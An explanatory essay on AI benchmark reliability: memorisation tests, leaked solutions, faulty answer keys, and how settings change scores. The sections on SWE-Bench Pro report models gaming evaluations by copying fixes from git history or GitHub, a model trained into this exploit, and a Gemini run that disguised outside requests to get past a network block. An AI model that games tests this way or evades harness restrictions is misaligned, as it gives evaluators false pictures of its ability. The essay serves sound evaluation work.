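If a model relies on memory, its score should fall when the wording changes. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways, once in different words and once by describing the main people or things instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. But an indirect question is also harder, since the model first has to work out what it's about. GPT-4o's own score rose from 58.8% on the originals to 67.7% on the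 paraphrases.

The largest reported drops, 19.8 points in both law and ethics, are also hard to trust. The subject scores on the original questions average 66.0% rather than 61.5%, even though the subjects had roughly equal numbers of questions and the models were the same.

Song and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. One or more copies of a model read each question and passed on a version of it, and another copy answered from that version alone. In the clean condition, one copy passed on the question as fully as it could. In the noisy conditions, between one and nine copies each deleted useful information, rewrote the question and added irrelevant material. Song and colleagues argue that damaged questions shouldn't consistently produce better answers unless the fragments prompt the model to recall the benchmark. With eight noisy copies, 10 of the 12 models beat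 their clean scores.

A simpler explanation is that several noisy copies of a question can together preserve more of it than one supposedly clean copy. With one noisy copy, only five models beat their clean scores, and 150 answers went from right to wrong while 112 went from wrong to right. With nine copies, 116 answers got worse and 180 improved. Repeating the experiment on newly written questions would help separate the two explanations.

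Rewording works better with code, because tests can check that a rewritten program still behaves the same way. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering the code, and rewriting the parts near the bug without fixing it. For instance, a Django class named `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the bug reports.

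With all these changes, four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest fall was on a subset of 300 tasks chosen for showing the most evidence of leakage. Three of the models were also tested with one change at a time. Rewording the bug report alone made no difference to two of them and lowered the third's score by 2 points, while renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The models seem to depend less on recognising a particular bug report than on familiarity with a famous project.

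Some of what a model has already seen is legitimate knowledge. A programmer who knows Django well can fix its bugs faster, and so can a model. But the model won't have that advantage on a company's private code.

### Writing a new test

Misleading names could also make any code harder to understand, whether or not the model had seen it. Chen and colleagues checked this by running OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. That supports the memory explanation, but the sample is small. On the older tasks, the disguise reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide. The number of steps the model took is stronger evidence, because the disguise raised it by 76% on the old tasks and by only 8% on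 the new ones.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on old and new items. In a well-known early example, GSM1k (2024), researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match those in GSM8K. A model that did much worse on the new problems had probably learned some of the old ones.

How much a score gap reveals about memorisation depends on how well the two tests match. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the 110 newer tasks, but the newer tasks may be harder, so the 30-point gap isn't a reliable measure of memorisation. A new test also won't detect training on near-identical tasks, because such training improves scores on both sets.

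### Answers found during the test

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of recall there when it questioned models. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding faults in about 30% of the tasks.

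By then, evaluators had found that models could look up the fixes instead of remembering them. Each task comes with a copy of a real project, and many of these copies included the full history kept by git, the software that records changes to code. A model could find the later change that fixed the bug in that history with a few commands. If it had internet access, it could also download the corrected code from GitHub. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, describes how it found models using these shortcuts and tried to block them.

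Training can teach a model to do this. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe how a model at their company, Poolside, improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training. Its score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, but it hadn't improved similarly on other benchmarks. The improvement came from the git history in the task files.

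*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how common this was. An auditing model read 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max without being shown which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the git history in 9%.

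When Cursor removed the history and restricted the internet, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, or about 100 fewer solved tasks. Opus had looked up the answers to about 400 tasks, so it could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those itself. The fall may overstate the effect of cheating, since the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

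Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so bias against a competitor doesn't explain the result. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point. Newer models can be better at finding leaked answers, so part of an apparent improvement in programming may be an improvement in searching. Jain also found more attempts to retrieve answers when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

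Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, also found that one leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. They cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which, after leaks were blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

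These shortcuts also affected published rankings. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that an audit by the company Datacurve found Claude models reading fixes from the git history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions this way. It switched to DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, rose from 65 to 76 points in the overall index and overtook Opus 4.8, which had 73. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, though, so contamination may not account for the whole change.

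### Closing the routes

The easiest remedy is to restrict what the model can access during the test. CAIS hid the git history and blocked five GitHub addresses, but warned that stronger models might find ways around these restrictions. Dan and colleagues allowed connections only to the server running the model. In one run, Google's Gemini made a request for outside code look like traffic to that server, but the harness still blocked it.

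Sealing a test makes it less realistic, since programmers use the web and a project's history all the time. Jain advises evaluators to decide which behaviour they want to measure and set up the harness accordingly. Sealing also doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version by Dan and colleagues, without access to the fixes. But the public fixes were older than the model, so it could have learned some of them in training.

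A model is less likely to have seen newer tasks. Some benchmarks keep adding recent bug reports, so evaluators can choose ones that appeared after a model's release. Others commission original tasks. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch, whose solutions never became part of the public projects. Such tasks are expensive, so benchmarks tend to have fewer of them, and later models can train on them once they are public.

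### Keeping the items private

A benchmark's makers can also keep some items private. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 858 held-out tasks and 276 commercial ones from start-ups, in addition to 731 public tasks. The drawback is that outsiders can't check private items for mistakes. OpenAI and others could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because they had the descriptions, tests and fixes.

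A secret test also gives an advantage to anyone who has access to it. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test while its competitors couldn't.

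Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about this arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and only received it around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, after the benchmark had launched. Epoch AI didn't explain until later who owned the problems and could see the solutions. It has said that it should have been more open with contributors.

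None of this shows that OpenAI trained a model on the problems, but outsiders can't easily rule it out. The 50 held-back solutions allow an independent but imprecise check. Each problem is worth 2 percentage points, and a score of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

An organisation that doesn't build competing models can hold the test instead. In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which runs models on data that their developers never see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers who contribute datasets receive comparisons of leading models, and developers who submit models can see how they compare on the same tasks. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

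Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. Readers also have to rely on NIST and its contributors to get the answers right. Because there are so few datasets at first, NIST warns against assuming that early results will predict how a model performs in other uses.

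## Are the reference answers correct?

A benchmark marks an output wrong whenever it disagrees with the reference answer, so a correct output can fail because the reference answer is wrong. Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against a *reference standard*, the best available way to find out whether a patient has the disease. For a new cancer scan, that might be a biopsy. If the biopsy needle misses a tumour that the scan found, the researchers record a false alarm, and the scan could have got a perfect score only by missing the tumour too.

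### Where the answers come from

Benchmarks made from exams use the examiners' official answers. Huang and colleagues checked how consistent these are in Taiwan, where examiners reuse questions. When the same question appeared in different years, the official answers agreed 99.91% of the time. In the remaining 0.09% of cases, at least one answer must be wrong, unless the correct answer changed in between. The error rate is probably higher than 0.09%, since an examiner who reuses a question may also copy a wrong answer.

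For very specialised questions, a single expert often writes both the question and the answer, and few other people can check them. Asking several experts to answer independently catches more errors, but it costs more, and experts can share a mistaken belief. If the benchmark's makers then keep only the questions on which the experts agree, they exclude the contested ones, which may be an important part of the job.

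Software tests check only the behaviour that their author had in mind. A correct program can fail because it uses a different function name, and a program that completes only half the task can pass.

Formal proof checking is stricter. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 problems that works this way. A false proof is very unlikely to pass, but someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. If the translation leaves out a condition, a model can prove an easier statement and get full marks. A Google project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI had AI translate the other 18. Epoch AI's staff aren't Lean experts, and they warn that there may be errors.

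Rubrics allow free-text answers, but their writers must decide in advance what a good answer contains. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a contest in which AI systems answered questions about the EU's AI Act. Some of the criteria that systems failed most often required a clear "no", on the assumption that the user wanted an unambiguous answer. The systems had written "not necessarily". A lawyer might well prefer the cautious wording, so these failures may only reflect a difference in taste.

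Benchmark makers can also have a model write the reference answers. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests how much the choice of model matters, using a benchmark that gives a definition and asks for the word. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, rebuild the lists of acceptable answers for 299 English items. The new list was identical to the old one for 61% of the items, and for another 28% it contained all the old answers and more. In Chinese, only 29% of the lists were identical. Switching to the new lists changed 5.4–7.4% of the failure labels in English and 17–26% in Chinese. The English lists that Llama wrote also favored Llama models most, probably because models from the same family tend to use similar wording.

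### What the documentation should include

Few readers can check the answers themselves, so they depend on the documentation. It should say who wrote the answers, what the writers' qualifications are, how many people reviewed each answer, and whether the reviewers worked out their own answer before seeing the official one. It should also give each answer's sources and date, the version of the corpus, and a log of every correction since. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) blames poor documentation for the difficulty of tracing MMLU's errors.

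The qualifications of the experts who check answers deserve more attention than they usually get. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested models on questions from medical exams and hired an independent expert to check 50 of a model grader's verdicts. The expert agreed with 49 of them. The expert was a licensed veterinarian, though a reader who saw only the words "independent expert" would probably imagine a doctor. The paper discloses this, so readers can decide how much weight to give the check.

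Even several rounds of review can miss an obvious mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 305 closed questions, one of which still had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers flagged it for correction in the published version.

Researchers often report agreement between two reviewers as *Cohen's kappa*. The formula is κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

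Suppose two reviewers look at 100 items. Both call 80 of them sound and 10 faulty, and they disagree about the other 10, with each reviewer calling five of those sound. They therefore agree on 90% of the items. But each reviewer calls 85% of items sound, so two people who labelled items at random in those proportions would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of them. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

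One pair of reviewers can have lower raw agreement than another but a higher kappa if they use their labels more evenly. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), two models sorted 1,215 answers into three categories and agreed on 87%, which gave a kappa of 0.80. The researchers point out that this only measures agreement among models. Two reviewers, whether models or people, can agree and both be wrong. The number of items also matters. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 between two people, but on only 40 items.

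### How faulty items change a score

The effect of faulty items on a score depends on how many there are and how often the model passes them. Let e be the share of items that are faulty, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and g its pass rate on the faulty ones. The sound items make up 1 − e of the corpus and contribute (1 − e)a to the score. The faulty items contribute eg. So

observed score = (1 − e)a + eg.

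Suppose a model answers 90% of sound items correctly (a = 0.90), but 10% of the benchmark's items are faulty (e = 0.10) and nobody can pass them (g = 0). The model scores 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, which is nine points below its accuracy on sound items. A perfect model would score 90%, and readers might mistake the faulty 10% for very hard questions.

The pass rate g varies with the type of fault. If a four-option question has the wrong key, a model that gives the right answer always fails, while one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time, so wrong keys lower the scores of good models most. If a coding task has lax tests, g can be close to 1, and the fault raises the score.

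Anyone who knows e and g can calculate the accuracy on sound items as a = (observed score − eg) / (1 − e), but g is rarely public. Evaluators who have a list of the faulty items and the model's result on each item can instead recalculate the score without the faulty ones.

### Wrong keys in MMLU

Gema and colleagues had people check MMLU questions by hand and label the errors, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. Some errors were copying mistakes, where the answer was B in the source but C in MMLU. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained an error, counting unclear wording as well as wrong reference answers.

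EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, tried a less laborious method in December 2026. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave another. The MMLU-Redux reviewers had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found that another 29 were wrong and couldn't settle the remaining six. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an answer that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

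One question is about an American who buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both US net exports and US GDP fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP measures what a country produces. The purchase adds to consumer spending and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so GDP does not change.

But the method missed most of the errors people found by hand. The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. The other 51, or 60%, would have stayed in the benchmark. Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 known ones gives 114 wrong keys, about 2.1% of the questions, and there may well be others that both methods missed.

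### FrontierMath's rising error rate

The estimated error rate of FrontierMath rose from about 5% to 42% in 19 months. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity when Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath*. Other reviewers then rechecked a random subsample and found that about one problem in 20 needed a correction.

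Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7% and says Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of 10%. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then reviewed the dataset, and Epoch AI released a second version on June 12.

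The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", which may explain why earlier reviewers missed them. These problems can take a specialist days to solve, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution is more likely to miss an error than one who solves the problem from scratch.

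The correction makes a large difference to older scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI has since put the error rate of FrontierMath's first version at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. When Epoch AI combines scores from different benchmarks, it divides each score by the highest possible score, which amounts to assuming that g = 0. By that method, the 50% becomes 50/57, or about 88%, and the 38% becomes 38/60, or about 63%.

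The result is sensitive to that assumption. If GPT-5.4 Pro had passed a tenth of the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, its accuracy on the sound ones would be about 80% instead of 88%. FrontierMath's answers are hard to guess, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong one by chance. But it might give the intended answer to a badly worded problem.

The new error rate also changes an earlier conclusion about what models couldn't do. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, across more than 100 runs. It estimated that even many more runs would not raise the total above 70%, and that about 20% of the problems were sound but out of reach. If 43% of the problems were faulty, only 57% were sound, so models may already have solved nearly all the sound problems at least once. This again assumes that they hadn't passed many faulty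 ones, but faulty problems probably explain much of the apparent limit on what models could solve.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to try to fix this problem. To choose its 500 tasks, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. The audit that led it to stop reporting scores covered 138 of the 500. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported.

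The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details missing from the task description. One task, from a code-checking tool called Pylint, is to add support for Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features outside the task. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

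The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Models had passed some of these tasks because of contamination, so the real gap is harder to work out. The audit also couldn't find many lax tests, because o3 tended to solve the tasks that accept bad code every time, and OpenAI selected for tasks it often failed.

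### How could a model score 80% on SWE-Bench Pro?

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This group judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the task, the tests and the original fix before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may be broken too.

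The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is odd if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because a model that solved every sound task and no others would score only 70%. The other 10.3 points must come from broken tasks, so by the formula the model passed at least 10.3/30, or about a third, of them. The minimum depends on which estimate is right:

| Who judged the tasks | Broken tasks | Highest score from sound tasks alone | Share of broken tasks the model must have passed |
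| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | at least 28% |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | about 30% | about 70% | at least 34% |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | at least 42% |

These are minimums because they assume the model solved every sound task. If it solved 95% of them, then by OpenAI's overall estimate it must have passed 46% of the broken ones.

Lax tests explain part of this. A task is easy to pass if its tests barely check the requested feature, and OpenAI counts such tasks as broken. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review found them in 4.1%. Even if the model passed all of the engineers' 9.4%, it would still need another 5 points from the other broken tasks, or about a fifth of them. On the agents' figures, it would need to pass about 15% of the other broken tasks.

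Prior exposure could explain many of the rest. A model that has seen the original fix, or finds it during the evaluation, can use the exact function name that a strict test requires. A model that hasn't seen the fix can also sometimes pick the right name for a vague task by following the project's naming habits. Some of the tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of which broken tasks the model passed, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed. An 80.3% score on this benchmark could include passes on broken tasks that make up for failures on sound ones.

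### When faults change the ranking

Faulty items can change every score a lot without changing which model comes first. After Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, all the scores went up but the rankings stayed similar. If every model fails the faulty items, each model's score is its accuracy on sound items multiplied by 1 − e. That factor is the same for every model, so it doesn't change their order.

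In their medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 12 models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks, then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit some of the answer keys. Opus judged the key wrong, outdated or open to dispute for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed, and for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. It flagged none of the 60 control questions, which every model had answered correctly. Removing all 125 flagged questions left the order of the models practically unchanged.

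The 65 questions that every model missed could not have changed the ranking, because they lowered every score by the same amount. The other 60 could have, since less than a point separates the leading models and a few wrong reference answers could be enough to swap them. The order stayed the same here, but Nananukul and Kejriwal still advise caution about such small differences.

The difference between two models' observed scores is (1 − e)(a₁ − a₂) + e(g₁ − g₂), where e is the share of faulty items, a is a model's pass rate on the sound items, and g is its pass rate on the faulty ones. Suppose 5% of items are faulty, and model A gets 97% of the sound ones right while model B gets 95%. The sound items put A ahead by 1.9 points in the overall score. If B's pass rate on the faulty items is 40 points higher than A's, B gains 2 points and overtakes A. This could happen if B had memorised the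 published answers, including the wrong ones.

Faulty questions are most likely to mislead when a benchmark is nearly saturated. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, 88 in all, were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models compared on the original questions, but came second on the revised ones. Anyone using the original ranking to choose a model for school mathematics would have rejected one of the best.

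### Disagreement and old answers

Many faulty items are ambiguous or have another defensible answer, but their key isn't plainly wrong. Opus flagged 125 questions in the medical benchmarks. It classed 63 as ambiguous and found another defensible answer for 37, while it called the key wrong for only 22 and outdated for three. One item asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of how well patients manage everyday activities, is enough on its own to measure how stroke patients are doing. Models have to answer from a study's abstract. The key is "yes", but all 12 models answered "no".

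Experts often disagree about such cases too. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three benchmarks in which several people had rated each item. Depending on the benchmark and the criterion, raters reached only partial consensus on 29–60% of items and low consensus on 3–50%. For every criterion, these two groups together made up more than a third of the items. Benchmark makers usually combine the ratings into one label, which hides the difference between contested items and those on which everyone agreed. A model can then lose marks for taking a position that several experts also took. Publishing the individual ratings would let evaluators report separate scores for agreed and contested items.

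Other answers are correct when written but become wrong later. The EU sometimes publishes corrections to its laws, and *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and corrected text. When five models answered them without access to documents, 57% of the replies matched neither version. Of the 127 replies that matched a version, 57 (45%) matched the uncorrected text. On a question about plastics that touch food, all five models answered that a certain laboratory test isn't mandatory, as in the original text, but the corrected text requires it.

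A benchmark whose answer key came from the original text would have marked that answer correct. A date on each reference answer at least lets readers see which version of the law it follows. Dates also help with questions about recent events. Some items in the Colombian law benchmark depend on court rulings from after the models' training data ended, so a wrong answer may only show that the model was trained before the ruling.

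### Using models to find bad keys

Models have made it much easier to look for faults, and OpenAI says they have found problems in coding benchmarks that would once have been impractical to find at scale. They are more useful for flagging questions for people to check than for determining the right answers.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them doesn't prove that the reference answer is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with the 26–27% expected if their errors were unrelated. All three models gave the same answer and contradicted the key on 134 questions, which the researchers published as candidates for review rather than as confirmed errors.

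On hard questions, even unanimous answers are often wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on MedXpertQA, which is very difficult, 79.0% were. The paper counted errors against the benchmarks' own answer keys, which probably contain some mistakes, but those are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 79%. In Yue and Vance's study, unanimous models were nearly always right, but the study used MMLU, which is easy for current models.

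Telling a model to doubt the consensus doesn't help much. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers, whereas documents that argued against the consensus changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. An auditor that can look things up should therefore do better than one that relies on memory, though most of the wrong answers didn't change even with the documents.

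In the medical audit, at least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of the 107 questions that all 12 models missed. Claude Opus 5.5, used for a second opinion, found fault with the key in only 59 of those cases and chose the other models' answer in only 45. No doctor has yet confirmed which of these keys are wrong, and Nananukul and Kejriwal published the flagged questions so that clinicians could review them.

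A model searching for errors can also report some that don't exist. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, checked a few in papers he knew. The first on the list was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was generous, but the evidence supported it, so it wasn't an error. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's mistakes, and that experts now have to spend time correcting them.

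Audits work better when someone checks every flagged item. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor audited Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate how thoroughly each task's tests covered its requirements. The benchmark's makers had already put each task through an average of three hours of human review. Claude rated 15 tasks 3 or lower out of 5. Gabor checked all 15 by hand and found real problems in 13.

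## Which model was tested, and under what conditions?

A score also depends on how the evaluator ran the model. When OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, it reported three scores on SWE-bench Verified: 39% with a public scaffold called Agentless, 48.9% in the main chart, and 61% with an internal scaffold meant to get the model's best performance. The model's name, its reasoning setting and the 477 tasks were the same each time.

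A score applies to a *configuration*, which is the model together with its prompt, settings, scaffold, provider and hardware. Some of these parts hardly affect the score, while others can change it by tens of points.

### The model behind the name

A company can change a product without changing the name of the model inside it. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. In early March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen. Later that month, a bug made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. In April, Anthropic added a line telling the model to keep its replies short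 to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. This lowered the scores of two models on one evaluation by 3%.

None of the three changes affected the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the models. An evaluator who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through the API in March would have got a valid score for the model, but not for Claude Code as people were using it. Anthropic had reversed all three by April 20.

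System prompts can also make a comparison unfair. In *compar:IA*, an arena run by the French government, proprietary models usually came with default instructions, while open models at first had none. This may have put the open models at a disadvantage (*compar:IA*, 2026).

### Prompts and temperature

Even a simple multiple-choice test has no standard procedure. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The libraries differ in prompt wording and in *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most probable piece.

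| Library | System prompt | Default temperature | What the prompt asks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | None | 0 | Step-by-step thinking |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Depends on the model | 0.5 | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with the letter |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | None | 1.0 | The letter |
| Groq's openbench | One sentence | 0.5 | A last line with the letter |

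Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, with different prompts and temperatures. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That six-point range is about 12 questions on this test, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the settings the same. This variation could hide a small effect from the prompt or temperature, but there is no sign of a large one.

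Newer models seem similarly robust to ordinary temperatures. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code that produces 3D objects, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro did equally well at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. The smaller Flash Lite was more sensitive and did best at 0.7. All three did worst at 2.0, the highest setting available.

Temperature matters more when a model is close to breaking down. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, after heavy compression. At a temperature of 0, the compressed model got stuck repeating itself in 28.8% of its answers. Raising the temperature to 0.6 reduced that to 18.0%, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%.

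Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes models that reject the setting and others that accept it but ignore it. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users kept reporting strange benchmark scores for the K2 Thinking model, and that wrong values for settings like temperature caused many of them. So Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in its API whenever the model is reasoning.

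### Reasoning effort and limits

Reasoning effort has a much larger effect. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at every effort level they could afford. These are the scores of GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest of the three OpenAI models they tested:

| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
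| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |

Someone who reads that this model scores 97% on AIME may then run it at low effort to save money, but at that setting its score is closer to 76%.

A higher effort setting doesn't always raise a model's score. In *CaveBench* (2026), models must work out the exact sequence of six events. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74% at high effort. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 15.5% at low effort to 21.5% at medium, then fell to 8% at high. That drop, from 43 correct answers out of 200 to 16, is too large to blame on chance. On the data-analysis tasks of *Argo-Bench* (2026), the same Gemini model scored almost the same at medium and high effort (26.9 and 26.2), so the large drop doesn't occur on every task.

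Effort labels don't mean the same thing for every model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offers only "none", "high" and "max". *Argo-Bench* notes that Kimi K3 treats a request for medium effort as a request for high effort. A chart that compares all models "at medium effort" may therefore compare quite different amounts of thinking.

A model's effort setting can also change how it gets its answers. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with the project history available. Its score rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra-high effort, and the share of tasks on which it read the published fix rose from 15.9% to 75.0%. When they removed the history and restricted the network, the model scored 59.1% at both levels. The estimates are rough because there were only 44 tasks, but the apparent benefit of thinking longer seems to have come mostly from looking up answers.

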